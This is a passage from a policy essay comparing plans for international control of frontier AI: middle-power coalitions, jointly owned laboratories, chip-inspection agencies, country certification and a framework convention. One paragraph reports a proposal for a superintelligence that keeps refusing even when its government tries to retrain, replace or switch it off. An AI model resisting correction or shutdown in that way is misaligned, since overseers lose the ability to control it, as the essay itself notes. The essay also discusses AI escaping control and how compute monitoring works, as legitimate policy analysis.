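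A training run is hard to call an armed attack, because the developer isn't using force and may not intend to harm anyone. The law doesn't treat even building a nuclear weapon as an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make bombs, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously. The International Court of Justice has never settled whether a state may strike before an attack, but in 2005 it held that Article 51 doesn't cover force used to protect wider security interests.

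The best argument from MIRI's drafters relies on the view, held by some lawyers, that a threat is imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack would come later. If a system could escape control as soon as training ended, the last chance to stop it would come before anything that looked like an attack. But the argument still requires that an attack would follow, and a government would have to show that the particular training run would produce such a system. The drafters acknowledge that nobody can predict which run that would be. Evidence that a state was about to use its AI to disable another country's defences would make a stronger case.

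Members also can't settle the question by agreeing among themselves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Under MIRI's draft, members, including both superpowers, promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. But the coalition would be claiming a right against governments that had made no such promise, two of which have vetoes in the Security Council. Cutting off trade is much easier to defend legally, since states are generally free to stop trading unless a treaty forbids it, and WTO rules have an exception for essential security interests.

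Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries will attack a rival's data centres to stop superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and perhaps with missiles. Their prediction is about great powers, and it doesn't establish that such attacks would be legal. Most middle powers couldn't attack a nuclear-armed state this way and expect to survive the response.

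### Pressure on one member at a time

The superpowers could target members individually, offering one a trade deal and threatening another's security guarantee. Leicht thinks this makes the plan unworkable, because it provides no way to back out and large rewards for defecting. A small member has little reason to stay, because its departure would barely change the coalition's chances and it would be safe anyway if the others succeeded. The members whose departure would matter most, such as the Netherlands and Japan, would come under the most pressure.

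Washington is already applying some pressure. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains, and the State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted partners in the group while also backing a rival vision of AI. Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs* (2026) describes how Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese-led organisation within three weeks. A bill in Congress would extend American export limits to equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The bill would give Washington more control over the exports that give the coalition its leverage.

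One of the drafters conceded in an online discussion that the first version of the proposal didn't deal with this. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, and thought that leaders who expected superintelligence to end their country's independence would be hard to bribe. The second point is more convincing, because harsh penalties for leaving would discourage governments from joining. Mutual insurance might work better. *This moment in history & role of middle powers*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, suggests pacts in which members respond together to tariffs on any one member, much as NATO members promise to defend each other. An AI coalition could add a fund to compensate the member that suffers most.

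Neither would replace American troops. Europe still relies on US security guarantees, according to Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026), and so do Japan and South Korea.

### Dependence on American AI

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024 they released 73 leading AI models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. When Washington restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access too. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls this "mere collateral damage" of a domestic decision. A deliberate cut-off that extended to cloud services would do far more harm. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) warns that Europe and the United States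 could drift into an interdependence in which one side has most of the leverage.

The drafters' partial answer is the entry-into-force rule, which spares members any large burden until the coalition is large enough to be effective. That solves the problem of going first, but a Spanish hospital would still have no other supplier on the day the treaty takes effect, so members would probably need a long transition or an exemption for existing models. Many members also want more AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls reliable AI systems "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress". A government that believes this will struggle to win support for import limits, even if it also fears superintelligence.

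### Sanctions that come too late

By the proposal's own logic, a government that thinks superintelligence is two to five years away and would bring permanent supremacy may accept enormous losses in the meantime. The drafters admit that even complete economic isolation might then fail, so they want the coalition to form early, while diplomacy and ordinary trade pressure could still be enough.

Export controls also work slowly, because they stop new chips from arriving but leave existing ones running. If a superpower's computing capacity would otherwise have doubled in the next year, a perfect embargo would hold it at its current level, half of what it had planned. That could stop a project that needed far more chips than anyone yet had, but it would do little against one that was nearly finished.

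In the same online discussion, the drafter replied that severe economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. He thought such deterrence had a good chance of working. This fits poorly with the group's earlier view of nuclear threats, and it means the plan relies on its most doubtful part once the rest has failed. The coalition looks most useful for applying pressure early, while a superpower's leaders are still undecided and the loss of suppliers and customers might sway them.

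### Bargaining for access instead

Tom Davidson starts from similar fears but gives almost the opposite advice in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, and he wants liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China and to secure something in return.

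Middle powers should first demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, with comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson thinks this might be enough to keep them prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States, and competition might force AI companies to sell cheaply. To secure access, middle powers could host data centres, invest in AI companies and become customers too valuable to lose.

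If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. For some of them, the threat isn't believable. Taiwan can't plausibly seek protection from the government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea would be risking an alliance they depend on against China and North Korea. Later, Davidson would have the allies demand switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The switches would give them real leverage, but the American government seems very unlikely to agree.

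Access might not protect middle powers once the United States was far ahead. Davidson would then want them to demand a pause, which he thinks Washington might refuse, and a guarantee built into superintelligence itself that it would not help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. To make the guarantee binding, the system would have to keep refusing even if a later American government tried to retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Davidson admits that this could permanently hand military and political power to AI, and that verifying the guarantee would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than inspecting a training run.

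Davidson's plan is easier to begin than the coalition, because a single government can negotiate for access tomorrow and gains something even if the later stages fail. But it does little about the danger that most worries Amadori's group, that nobody will be able to control the system at all. A guarantee that the system will behave well is worthless if the developer can't control it. Davidson's plan is better for a government that mainly fears American domination, and the coalition is better for one that mainly fears losing control of AI.

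Middle powers would find it difficult to follow both for long. Buying more American AI and hosting American data centres makes a later embargo more painful, and countries that had already used their chip exports to win access would have to give up that access to enforce a ban. Davidson advises middle powers against building frontier AI themselves because he thinks they would struggle to catch up. After the June restrictions, Leicht came to think that a country that wanted real independence might have to try, however expensive it was, and the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that middle powers share the cost.

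## A jointly owned laboratory

States that build frontier AI together have less need to inspect each other, because their own people do the work. A Dutch engineer at a laboratory that her government partly owns can see which model it is training, how many chips it is using and what the test results are. Inspectors could learn as much about a rival's data centre only with power meters, sealed records and a trusted place to check them.

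How much inspection a jointly owned laboratory replaces depends on whether anyone else may work at the frontier. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing frontier work at one laboratory and banning it everywhere else. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose pooling the resources of countries that trail the United States and China, while leaving everyone else free to compete. (Adrien Abecassis, of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the Abecassis who helped draft MIRI's treaty.) The package Haydn Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

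### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban elsewhere

Only MAGIC could train a model above 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues want constant oversight by people who can abort a run, rather than reliance on audits of finished models, because a system may become dangerous during training. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a lower "danger threshold". Between the two limits, a developer would have to show that its model was safe, under the supervision of MAGIC or a MAGIC-certified regulator.

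The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for versions that researchers can understand and keep within known limits. It would make them more capable only after proving them safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this could be slow and that ordinary models would outperform the safer ones in open competition, which the ban is meant to prevent.

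Any state could join. The United States and China might champion the project. It could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and a treaty would then link those bans. Members would first receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries made with specialised systems, because sharing these costs almost nothing. If the laboratory later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members would share the income. Members would refuse to sell AI chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

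The model weights would be stored at a site with no connection to outside networks. Staff would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison for leaking. They couldn't take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

The proposal includes no funding formula, voting rule or exit clause, the terms governments would argue about most. Without a voting rule, it's impossible to tell whether Washington or Beijing could veto the next training run. The proposal also doesn't cover what would happen to models that companies had already trained above the limit.

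### The Oxford blueprint: a laboratory for those behind

The blueprint, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, is meant for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its economic argument is that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post summarising the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and running the finished model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, and each could run the model itself so that sensitive requests stayed within its borders.

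Members would contribute money, computing, data or staff. Abecassis and colleagues point to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where states pay in proportion to their means. They suggest that a member's rights to use the models could depend on its contribution. The researchers would work at a few central sites. Appointed managers would run the project and member governments would oversee it, but the blueprint has no voting rule.

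The proposal gives little detail on security. It favours data centres that members own and host, because a foreign owner could tamper with a model or cut off access, but it includes no plan for keeping the weights secret. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Publishing them would make theft pointless, but would also make them available to people who want to misuse them. Outsiders could take part as research partners, and those that didn't would face no ban or penalty.

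Public AI (2025) earlier proposed an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker that caught up with its American rivals. Airbus is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, but an AI laboratory would have less time to catch up, because an airliner can sell for decades while a frontier model is out of date within a year or so.

### What shared staff can't see

A joint laboratory makes its own work easier to verify. If several governments have engineers on a project, none of them can easily misreport the project's size, skip agreed tests or release a different model from the one tested.

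MAGIC's security rules would limit what member states could learn from having scientists inside, because scientists working in separate groups would each see only part of the project. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect many states to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research, so most members would have nobody inside and would have to trust those that did, or ask for inspections.

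The larger gap is outside the laboratory, because a government could send its best-known researchers to MAGIC and train a secret model at home. In a country with a million H100s, inspectors would have to account for 99.97% of all computing over 90 days to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, and nothing done at the laboratory in Singapore would help them do that. The joint project could make cheating easier, because researchers returning home would know which methods worked.

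In practice, an exclusive laboratory would need most of the chip counting and site inspections in MIRI's treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues think that enforcing the ban at home would need no new monitoring, since cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That tracking might catch a start-up that rents its chips, but not an army or a large company that owns them. They also say that members must verify one another's enforcement, and they suggest a directory of chips.

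The monopoly simplifies one part of that inspection, because any run above the limit outside the laboratory is a violation, whatever its purpose.

The blueprint needs no such inspection because its members would remain free to run national projects alongside the joint one. The blueprint could still be useful to a later treaty, since a data centre that several countries own and have examined might host the confidential checks that the Oxford verification report describes.

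### The blueprint's costs against 2026

Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimated $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and $3 billion for the computer cluster used for Grok 3. They assume that the cost of the leading training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and that of the leading cluster by 1.9. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. The last column below applies that rate to the same starting point.

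| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster | Training run at 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections exclude salaries and cover only one run and one cluster, while a leading company may need several a year. Dario Amodei, cited in the blueprint, expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the blueprint's own figure. Companies rarely publish what a run costs, so outsiders cannot determine which figure is right.

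Total investment is easier to check. Abecassis and colleagues cite over $300 billion of expected American spending on AI infrastructure in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026. That would buy more than 120 clusters at the blueprint's price for that year, although much of the money is spent on serving customers. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect the blueprint's members to match such sums. They hope better methods will make up some of the difference, as they did for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

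Its assumptions about computing have held up poorly. In October 2025, by its count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000, and the other G7 countries together 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues relied on five EU "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, opening by 2027. The plan was reasonable on paper, since half a million H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, roughly the scale that the trend described earlier implies for the largest runs of late 2026.

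The EU opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories only in July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* says that building hasn't begun. Public money is meant to cover 34% of the cost of the chips and no other costs, and companies doubt that enough customers want to train their own models. Europe's existing public machines are far smaller. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 graphics processors (GPUs), would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP if each GPU ran at an H100's realistic speed.

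The blueprint's view of the available talent is also optimistic. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone born in India or France who now works for an American company, so it doesn't show how many would move. Leicht adds that private investors in middle powers have too little capital for a frontier project, so governments would have to pay. He recognises that some readers will take his plan as proof that the idea can't work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match the leaders in every part of the industry and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient.

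### The laboratory seven governments announced

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It seems to have grown out of a Franco-German plan for a "European Frontier AI Initiative", which CFG expected to start in early 2026. EFAI is due to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

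Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the states will form a public consortium that holds their computing time, and that the consortium will own a non-profit laboratory that hires researchers and chooses projects. Other states can join. The first phase is supposed to bring together over €1 billion in resources, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chip maker AMD and the German group Schwarz. Part of that will come as computing time and engineering help. The total is close to what the blueprint expected a single leading training run to cost in 2026.

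The seven states are also considering whether to supply 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips performed like H100s, they would provide 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and the five-year total would be less than a single training run of 10^27 FLOP requires. Newer chips would provide more computation per hour, but many teams will have to share the hours.

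Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls EFAI a laboratory for frontier models. Its stated subjects are models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, so it may not try to compete with the leading chatbots. The founders favour open science but haven't decided who may use the results or the weights. They have announced no limit on what members may build separately. EFAI is therefore much closer to the blueprint than to MAGIC. It could break MAGIC's ban with less than 1% of one year's computing.

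Other joint projects are looser. ICT Business reports in *Canada and Germany Step Up AI Cooperation* that the two countries have agreed to expand computing capacity and support research together, but not to build a laboratory. Taylor and Tan suggest in *AI Multilateralism* that a few middle powers start with jointly owned tools for tasks such as biosecurity monitoring and expand over 36 months.

### Power, theft and delay

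The only body allowed to build the most capable AI would be worth taking over. Miotti would also have MAGIC maintain a "kill switch" that could halt training or withdraw models already in use. Supporters can fairly reply that a few companies make these decisions now, with less accountability. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold AI from everyone else. Both replies depend on no member dominating. A host government could send soldiers into the building, and until MAGIC has a voting rule, two or three large states might control it without force. This objection applies less to the blueprint, because companies inside and outside its member states could keep developing AI.

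Members might also steal from the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. Stolen model weights, by contrast, would be usable at once. Tighter vetting would reduce the risk, but each researcher it excluded would leave a member government with one fewer person to observe the laboratory's work.

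International projects are also often slow. ITER, the fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, is more than a decade behind its original schedule. CFG wants EFAI to avoid decisions by consensus, and the blueprint would let managers act between meetings of governments. This would probably help, though a state that can be outvoted may contribute less. Delay matters much more for the blueprint than for MAGIC, because the blueprint's laboratory would have competitors and would fall further behind them each month. MAGIC would have a monopoly, so it could take ten years over a safety problem if the ban held.

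Without a ban, a joint laboratory might just add another competitor to the race. At the summit where EFAI was launched, Emmanuel Macron said "we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push companies to behave better. Some researchers do care about how responsible a project is, but companies can offer them far more computing power.

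EFAI at its present size is unlikely to make American or Chinese developers work faster. If it grew into what the blueprint describes, several more governments would have a frontier programme and a reason to resist limits on it. One shared laboratory would at least be easier to inspect than seven national ones, provided its owners had agreed not to build their own.

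## An inspection agency and country certification for all states

Few states will ever train a frontier model, but many could host a data centre where someone else trains one. If a treaty covers only the leading AI countries, developers can move to a country with plenty of chips and no rules. Haydn Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

Two proposals aim to bring nearly every state under common rules. Belfield proposes a chip treaty like the NPT and an international agency that would monitor AI projects as the IAEA monitors nuclear facilities. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify each country's regulation, while each country would police its own companies. Both proposals rely on trade to attract members.

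### Four parts that depend on each other

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts from national law and adds three international parts.

- **National rules.** Developers notify their government before a training run above roughly 10^26 FLOP. Later they might need its permission, and independent testers would examine the model before release.
- **An International AI Agency (IAIA).** It turns national rules into common standards, checks compliance and helps members benefit from AI.
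- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's standards.
- **A US-led partnership.** Allied governments and companies train frontier models together.

The agency can only check compliance with rules that governments have already passed. Its findings matter because chip exporters, who can't easily inspect their customers themselves, rely on them. The NPT similarly forbids its members to export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply.

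Only a few governments would have to enforce the chip agreement, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that states couldn't escape it by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years. The need for new chips gives a state that wants a competitive AI industry a good reason to comply, but it is a much weaker restraint on a state that only wants to finish one dangerous training run with the chips it has.

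Many states would also be outside the agency at first. Belfield expects it to start with American allies and without China, because China objects to the export controls and the allies fear Chinese spying. If China stayed outside, it could sell its own chips to states that had failed an inspection.

The partnership is the part most likely to cause problems for the other three. Belfield would put its computing clusters in the United States and expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting allies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access. Chip makers might eventually sell their newest products to the partnership first, or only to it, and older ones to everyone else. The US government would then lead the largest AI project, control much of the chip supply and have great influence over the agency meant to oversee both.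 The other three parts could work without the partnership, and would look more neutral without it.

### What the agency would inspect

The agency would start with simple checks, such as whether a company had provided the level of security it promised for a dangerous model. It would then monitor chips remotely. An auditor could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

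Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, and might only check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. This could take little work. To hide a training run on a tenth of a data centre's chips, the operator would have to tamper with all of those chips. Inspectors who examined 29 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, whatever the size of the data centre. They would still have to recognise the tampering, and would learn nothing about chips the state had hidden elsewhere.

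States with and without frontier AI would make different promises.

| | States with frontier AI | States without it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | To regulate their developers, open large data centres to the agency and sell the best chips only to compliant states | To apply the agency's standards to any large data centre, track imported chips and refuse to host secret training runs |
| Receive | Assurance that other states won't undercut their rules | Access to chips, training, help with computing infrastructure and a role in joint projects |

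Belfield accepts that this may take years or decades. The IAEA, founded in 1957, agreed its model for inspections about thirteen years later. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach the same point around 2040.

He hoped that the international network of AI safety institutes would grow into the agency. The network is still far from inspecting data centres, and national rules in the United States have weakened since Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement.

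### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. To qualify, a country would have to pass laws that met the organisation's standards and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require three kinds of licence:

- one for each model that takes more than about 10^24 FLOP to train
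- one for each company that trains such models
- one for each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies and would have to account for the chips it bought

MIRI's treaty would ban training above the same 10^24 FLOP.

Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. The organisation could make these trade limits a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. This would make punishment the default, whereas under most treaties governments have to find the political will to punish a violator. But if a country with a large market left, other members might drop the rule to keep trading with it.

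The system covers only civilian AI and exempts anything built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues expect military limits to take longer, and hope the civilian rules will serve as a trial for them.

### One country's certificate, won and lost

Suppose Malaysia applies for certification. Its parliament passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. If the regulator can't find enough experts, it can ask the IAIO to monitor Malaysian companies on its behalf, but Malaysia still has to impose any penalties itself.

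The IAIO's auditors first compare the law with the standards. Then they look for evidence that the law works, for example by comparing data centres' declared chips with sales records and asking whether the regulator has ever refused a licence. If they are satisfied, Malaysian companies can sell AI products to members and Malaysia becomes eligible to buy advanced chips, though an exporting country may still refuse a sale for other reasons.

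A year later, a company rents a Malaysian data centre with 20,000 H100s and trains a model without a licence, using 10^25 FLOP, which takes about two weeks at a realistic speed. The regulator doesn't notice. The auditors discover the run at their next visit and find that the regulator has stopped checking data centres.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, has a procedure for this kind of failure. It puts the country on a public "grey list", and the country commits to fixing its weaknesses by agreed dates. If Malaysia did nothing, the IAIO would withdraw its certificate. Members would stop buying AI services from Malaysia and selling it chips, but the 20,000 chips already there would keep working. To get the certificate back, Malaysia would have to fix the weaknesses and let auditors confirm the fixes on site.

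This procedure can correct a negligent regulator, but it is too slow to stop a training run, because the company would have had its model for months before Malaysia lost anything.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council tracks certified wood through a chain of certified firms, but a car maker may not know which AI model its supplier's engineers used. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only if they control a bottleneck. She suggests creating one by registering the interfaces through which other software uses advanced models. Members could then block an uncertified online service more easily, but they still couldn't tell which model an imported car's designers had used.

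### The record in aviation, finance and shipping

Trager and colleagues base their proposal on three organisations that already audit governments. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), is a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees aviation safety and publishes the results. It can't ground aircraft, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country doesn't meet ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related rules.

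A state that does badly in an audit can receive help as well as punishment. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan then resolved the most serious problem the audit had found.

Many aviation regulators are still weak. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, the average state scored 69% for safety oversight in 2025. The main weaknesses were in fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. AI regulators would probably find it even harder to keep staff, because AI companies pay well.

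Flying has become much safer. Trager and colleagues count 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*, which uses a broader count, reports 95 accidents in 2024 and 85 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. Aviation regulators can learn from a crash and prevent the next one, but many supporters of a treaty fear that a single AI failure could be irreversible. If so, a good average safety record would offer little reassurance.

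FATF provides better evidence that audits change what governments do. Trager and colleagues report that 36% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. The increase shows that governments passed laws and set up procedures, but not that criminals laundered less money, which is very hard to measure. FATF's newest round of evaluations puts more weight on results, which suggests that good laws had not been enough.

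Countries also work to get off the grey list. In October 2025, FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa after they completed their plans (FATF, 2025). It added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia after successful visits (FATF, 2026). That left 22 countries on the list, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

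The separate blacklist, for the most serious cases, still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Listing seems to work on governments that want normal access to foreign banks, but it has much less effect on those that are already isolated or have decided to accept the consequences. An AI certificate would probably work similarly. It could persuade a country like Malaysia to hire inspectors, but a government that expected to win a race to superintelligence would care much less about losing its certificate.

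In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states but can't punish them. Other countries' ports can, however, detain or turn away ships from a state that fails. Trager and colleagues say the economic consequences can be serious, though this describes an incentive and doesn't measure its effect. But shipowners anywhere can register their vessels in a country with lighter rules, and AI companies could likewise move their training to the most lenient certified country. Ports can catch bad ships because ships have to dock somewhere, while AI services arrive over the internet without passing through customs.

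### Secrecy and speed

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats audits of governments as less intrusive than inspections of large data centres. Under certification, foreigners would not normally enter a leading company's data centre, so the only regulator to learn the company's secrets would be its own government.

Even the people who write the standards need some sensitive knowledge. To set a compute threshold, they have to know how efficient the best training methods are. They could estimate this without seeing the methods, from the compute used to train a model and the model's test scores. A leading state could also recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though other states might then suspect that it was protecting its own companies.

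| | Inspection agency | Country certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks companies | National regulators, and later the agency's inspectors | National regulators, or the certifying body on request |
| Risk to secrets | Higher, because foreign staff enter data centres | Lower, except where a state asks for outside monitoring |
| Time to set up | Years or decades | Potentially months to agree, longer to build regulators |
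| Time to notice a violation | Potentially days, with remote monitoring | Until the next audit, if the national regulator misses it |

Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. Their best precedent for this pace is the Chicago Convention, which founded ICAO. In September 1944, President Roosevelt invited governments to negotiate, and they signed the convention on 7 December. The organisation might not need a treaty, since ICANN, which manages internet domain names, began without one.

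*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which also proposed an international AI organisation, was more cautious. It argued that governments wouldn't give such a body strong powers until they agreed on its purpose, its membership and the issues it should regulate. They still don't agree on these things. In aviation, the leading powers shared an interest in safe flights. Trager and colleagues concede that these powers' interests diverge more in AI, and that some may see monitoring as a chance to learn about a rival's best companies.

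### Whether a two-tier treaty freezes the leaders' advantage

Belfield expects critics to say that his chip agreement would divide states as unfairly as the NPT, which lets only five keep nuclear weapons. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import large numbers of advanced chips and might resent new conditions on those chips.

The charge is more serious for AI in one respect. Most states never wanted a nuclear bomb, and the NPT let them have nuclear power. With AI, the models that might be dangerous are also the profitable ones, so a state that can't build frontier models gives up a large industry.

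Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, raises a related objection to Dario Amodei's plan for democracies to share chips with one another and restrict their adversaries' access. Ryan argues that a closed group can't see what happens in the countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they didn't help to write. He wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards. Belfield's agency would face the same objection as long as it consisted of American allies.

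Belfield replies that export controls already divide the world, and that under his agreement states would at least know how to qualify for chips. This is a fair answer to countries that can't buy chips now, but a country that already buys them freely would only take on an extra obligation.

Belfield's other reply is that the leaders could share the benefits. Like the IAEA, the AI agency would inspect its members and also help them, in this case by building their skills and computing capacity. He cites a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI. At 2025 prices, that would buy fewer than 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the chips in one large training cluster. The fund could support useful projects in health or farming, but it wouldn't help anyone catch up with the leaders.

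Developing countries may be able to negotiate for more. Belfield compares a possible bargain to the UN biodiversity agreements, under which rich countries share benefits in return for genetic resources. Developing countries could offer data, and rich countries would want their help to prevent misuse. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give developing countries.

Sharing finished models or money would make the treaty more generous, but the recipients would still depend on the states that decide who gets chips. Reserving places for countries that qualify later to develop frontier AI would answer the criticism better, but there would be more frontier developers to inspect.

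Certification holds all countries to the same standard, but the standard is harder to meet for a country with no regulator, which is why the monitoring service matters. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving some board seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries. New leaders could gain seats as others fell behind, but the current leaders would have the most say over the first rules.

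### When the leaders refuse inspection

The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this design would exempt the states that lead in AI. The United States has most of the computing capacity in the Oxford blueprint's count, so an agency that couldn't enter American data centres would learn little about frontier AI.

Certification avoids this confrontation because American officials would inspect American companies. The United States might accept an audit of its regulators, as other rich countries already accept audits from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which recently evaluated Belgium and Canada. But the United States would fail an audit today because it has no licensing system for frontier models. China, which requires registration and testing, might come closer to passing.

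Other members would then have to stop importing American AI, which many of them depend on. They would be more likely to weaken the standard or certify the United States anyway. FATF's record gives little reason to expect members to impose the full penalty on the most powerful among them, since none of the countries it added to or removed from its grey list at the meetings above is a leading financial centre.

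States could also use the exemption for sensitive government work to avoid oversight. If the US government took control of frontier development through a partnership like Belfield's, it could claim that the most important training runs were no longer civilian. Belfield suggests that rivals could inspect the partnership, or at least receive redacted risk assessments from it, but he doesn't expect it to admit China.

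A treaty could combine the two designs, using certification for the many states with few large data centres and concentrating inspectors on the few countries that have most of the chips. That would reverse the NPT's arrangement by putting the strictest checks on the most powerful members. Those members would probably agree only if each wanted access to the others' data centres more than it wanted to protect its own.

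## A framework convention open to every state

In a framework convention, states can postpone the hardest terms, which they would have to settle before an inspection agency could start work. They first sign a treaty that sets a goal and some general duties and creates a standing conference of all the members. Later they negotiate protocols, which are further treaties that add specific limits. Each government ratifies each protocol separately, so it can join the convention without accepting any particular limit.

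### General duties first, limits later

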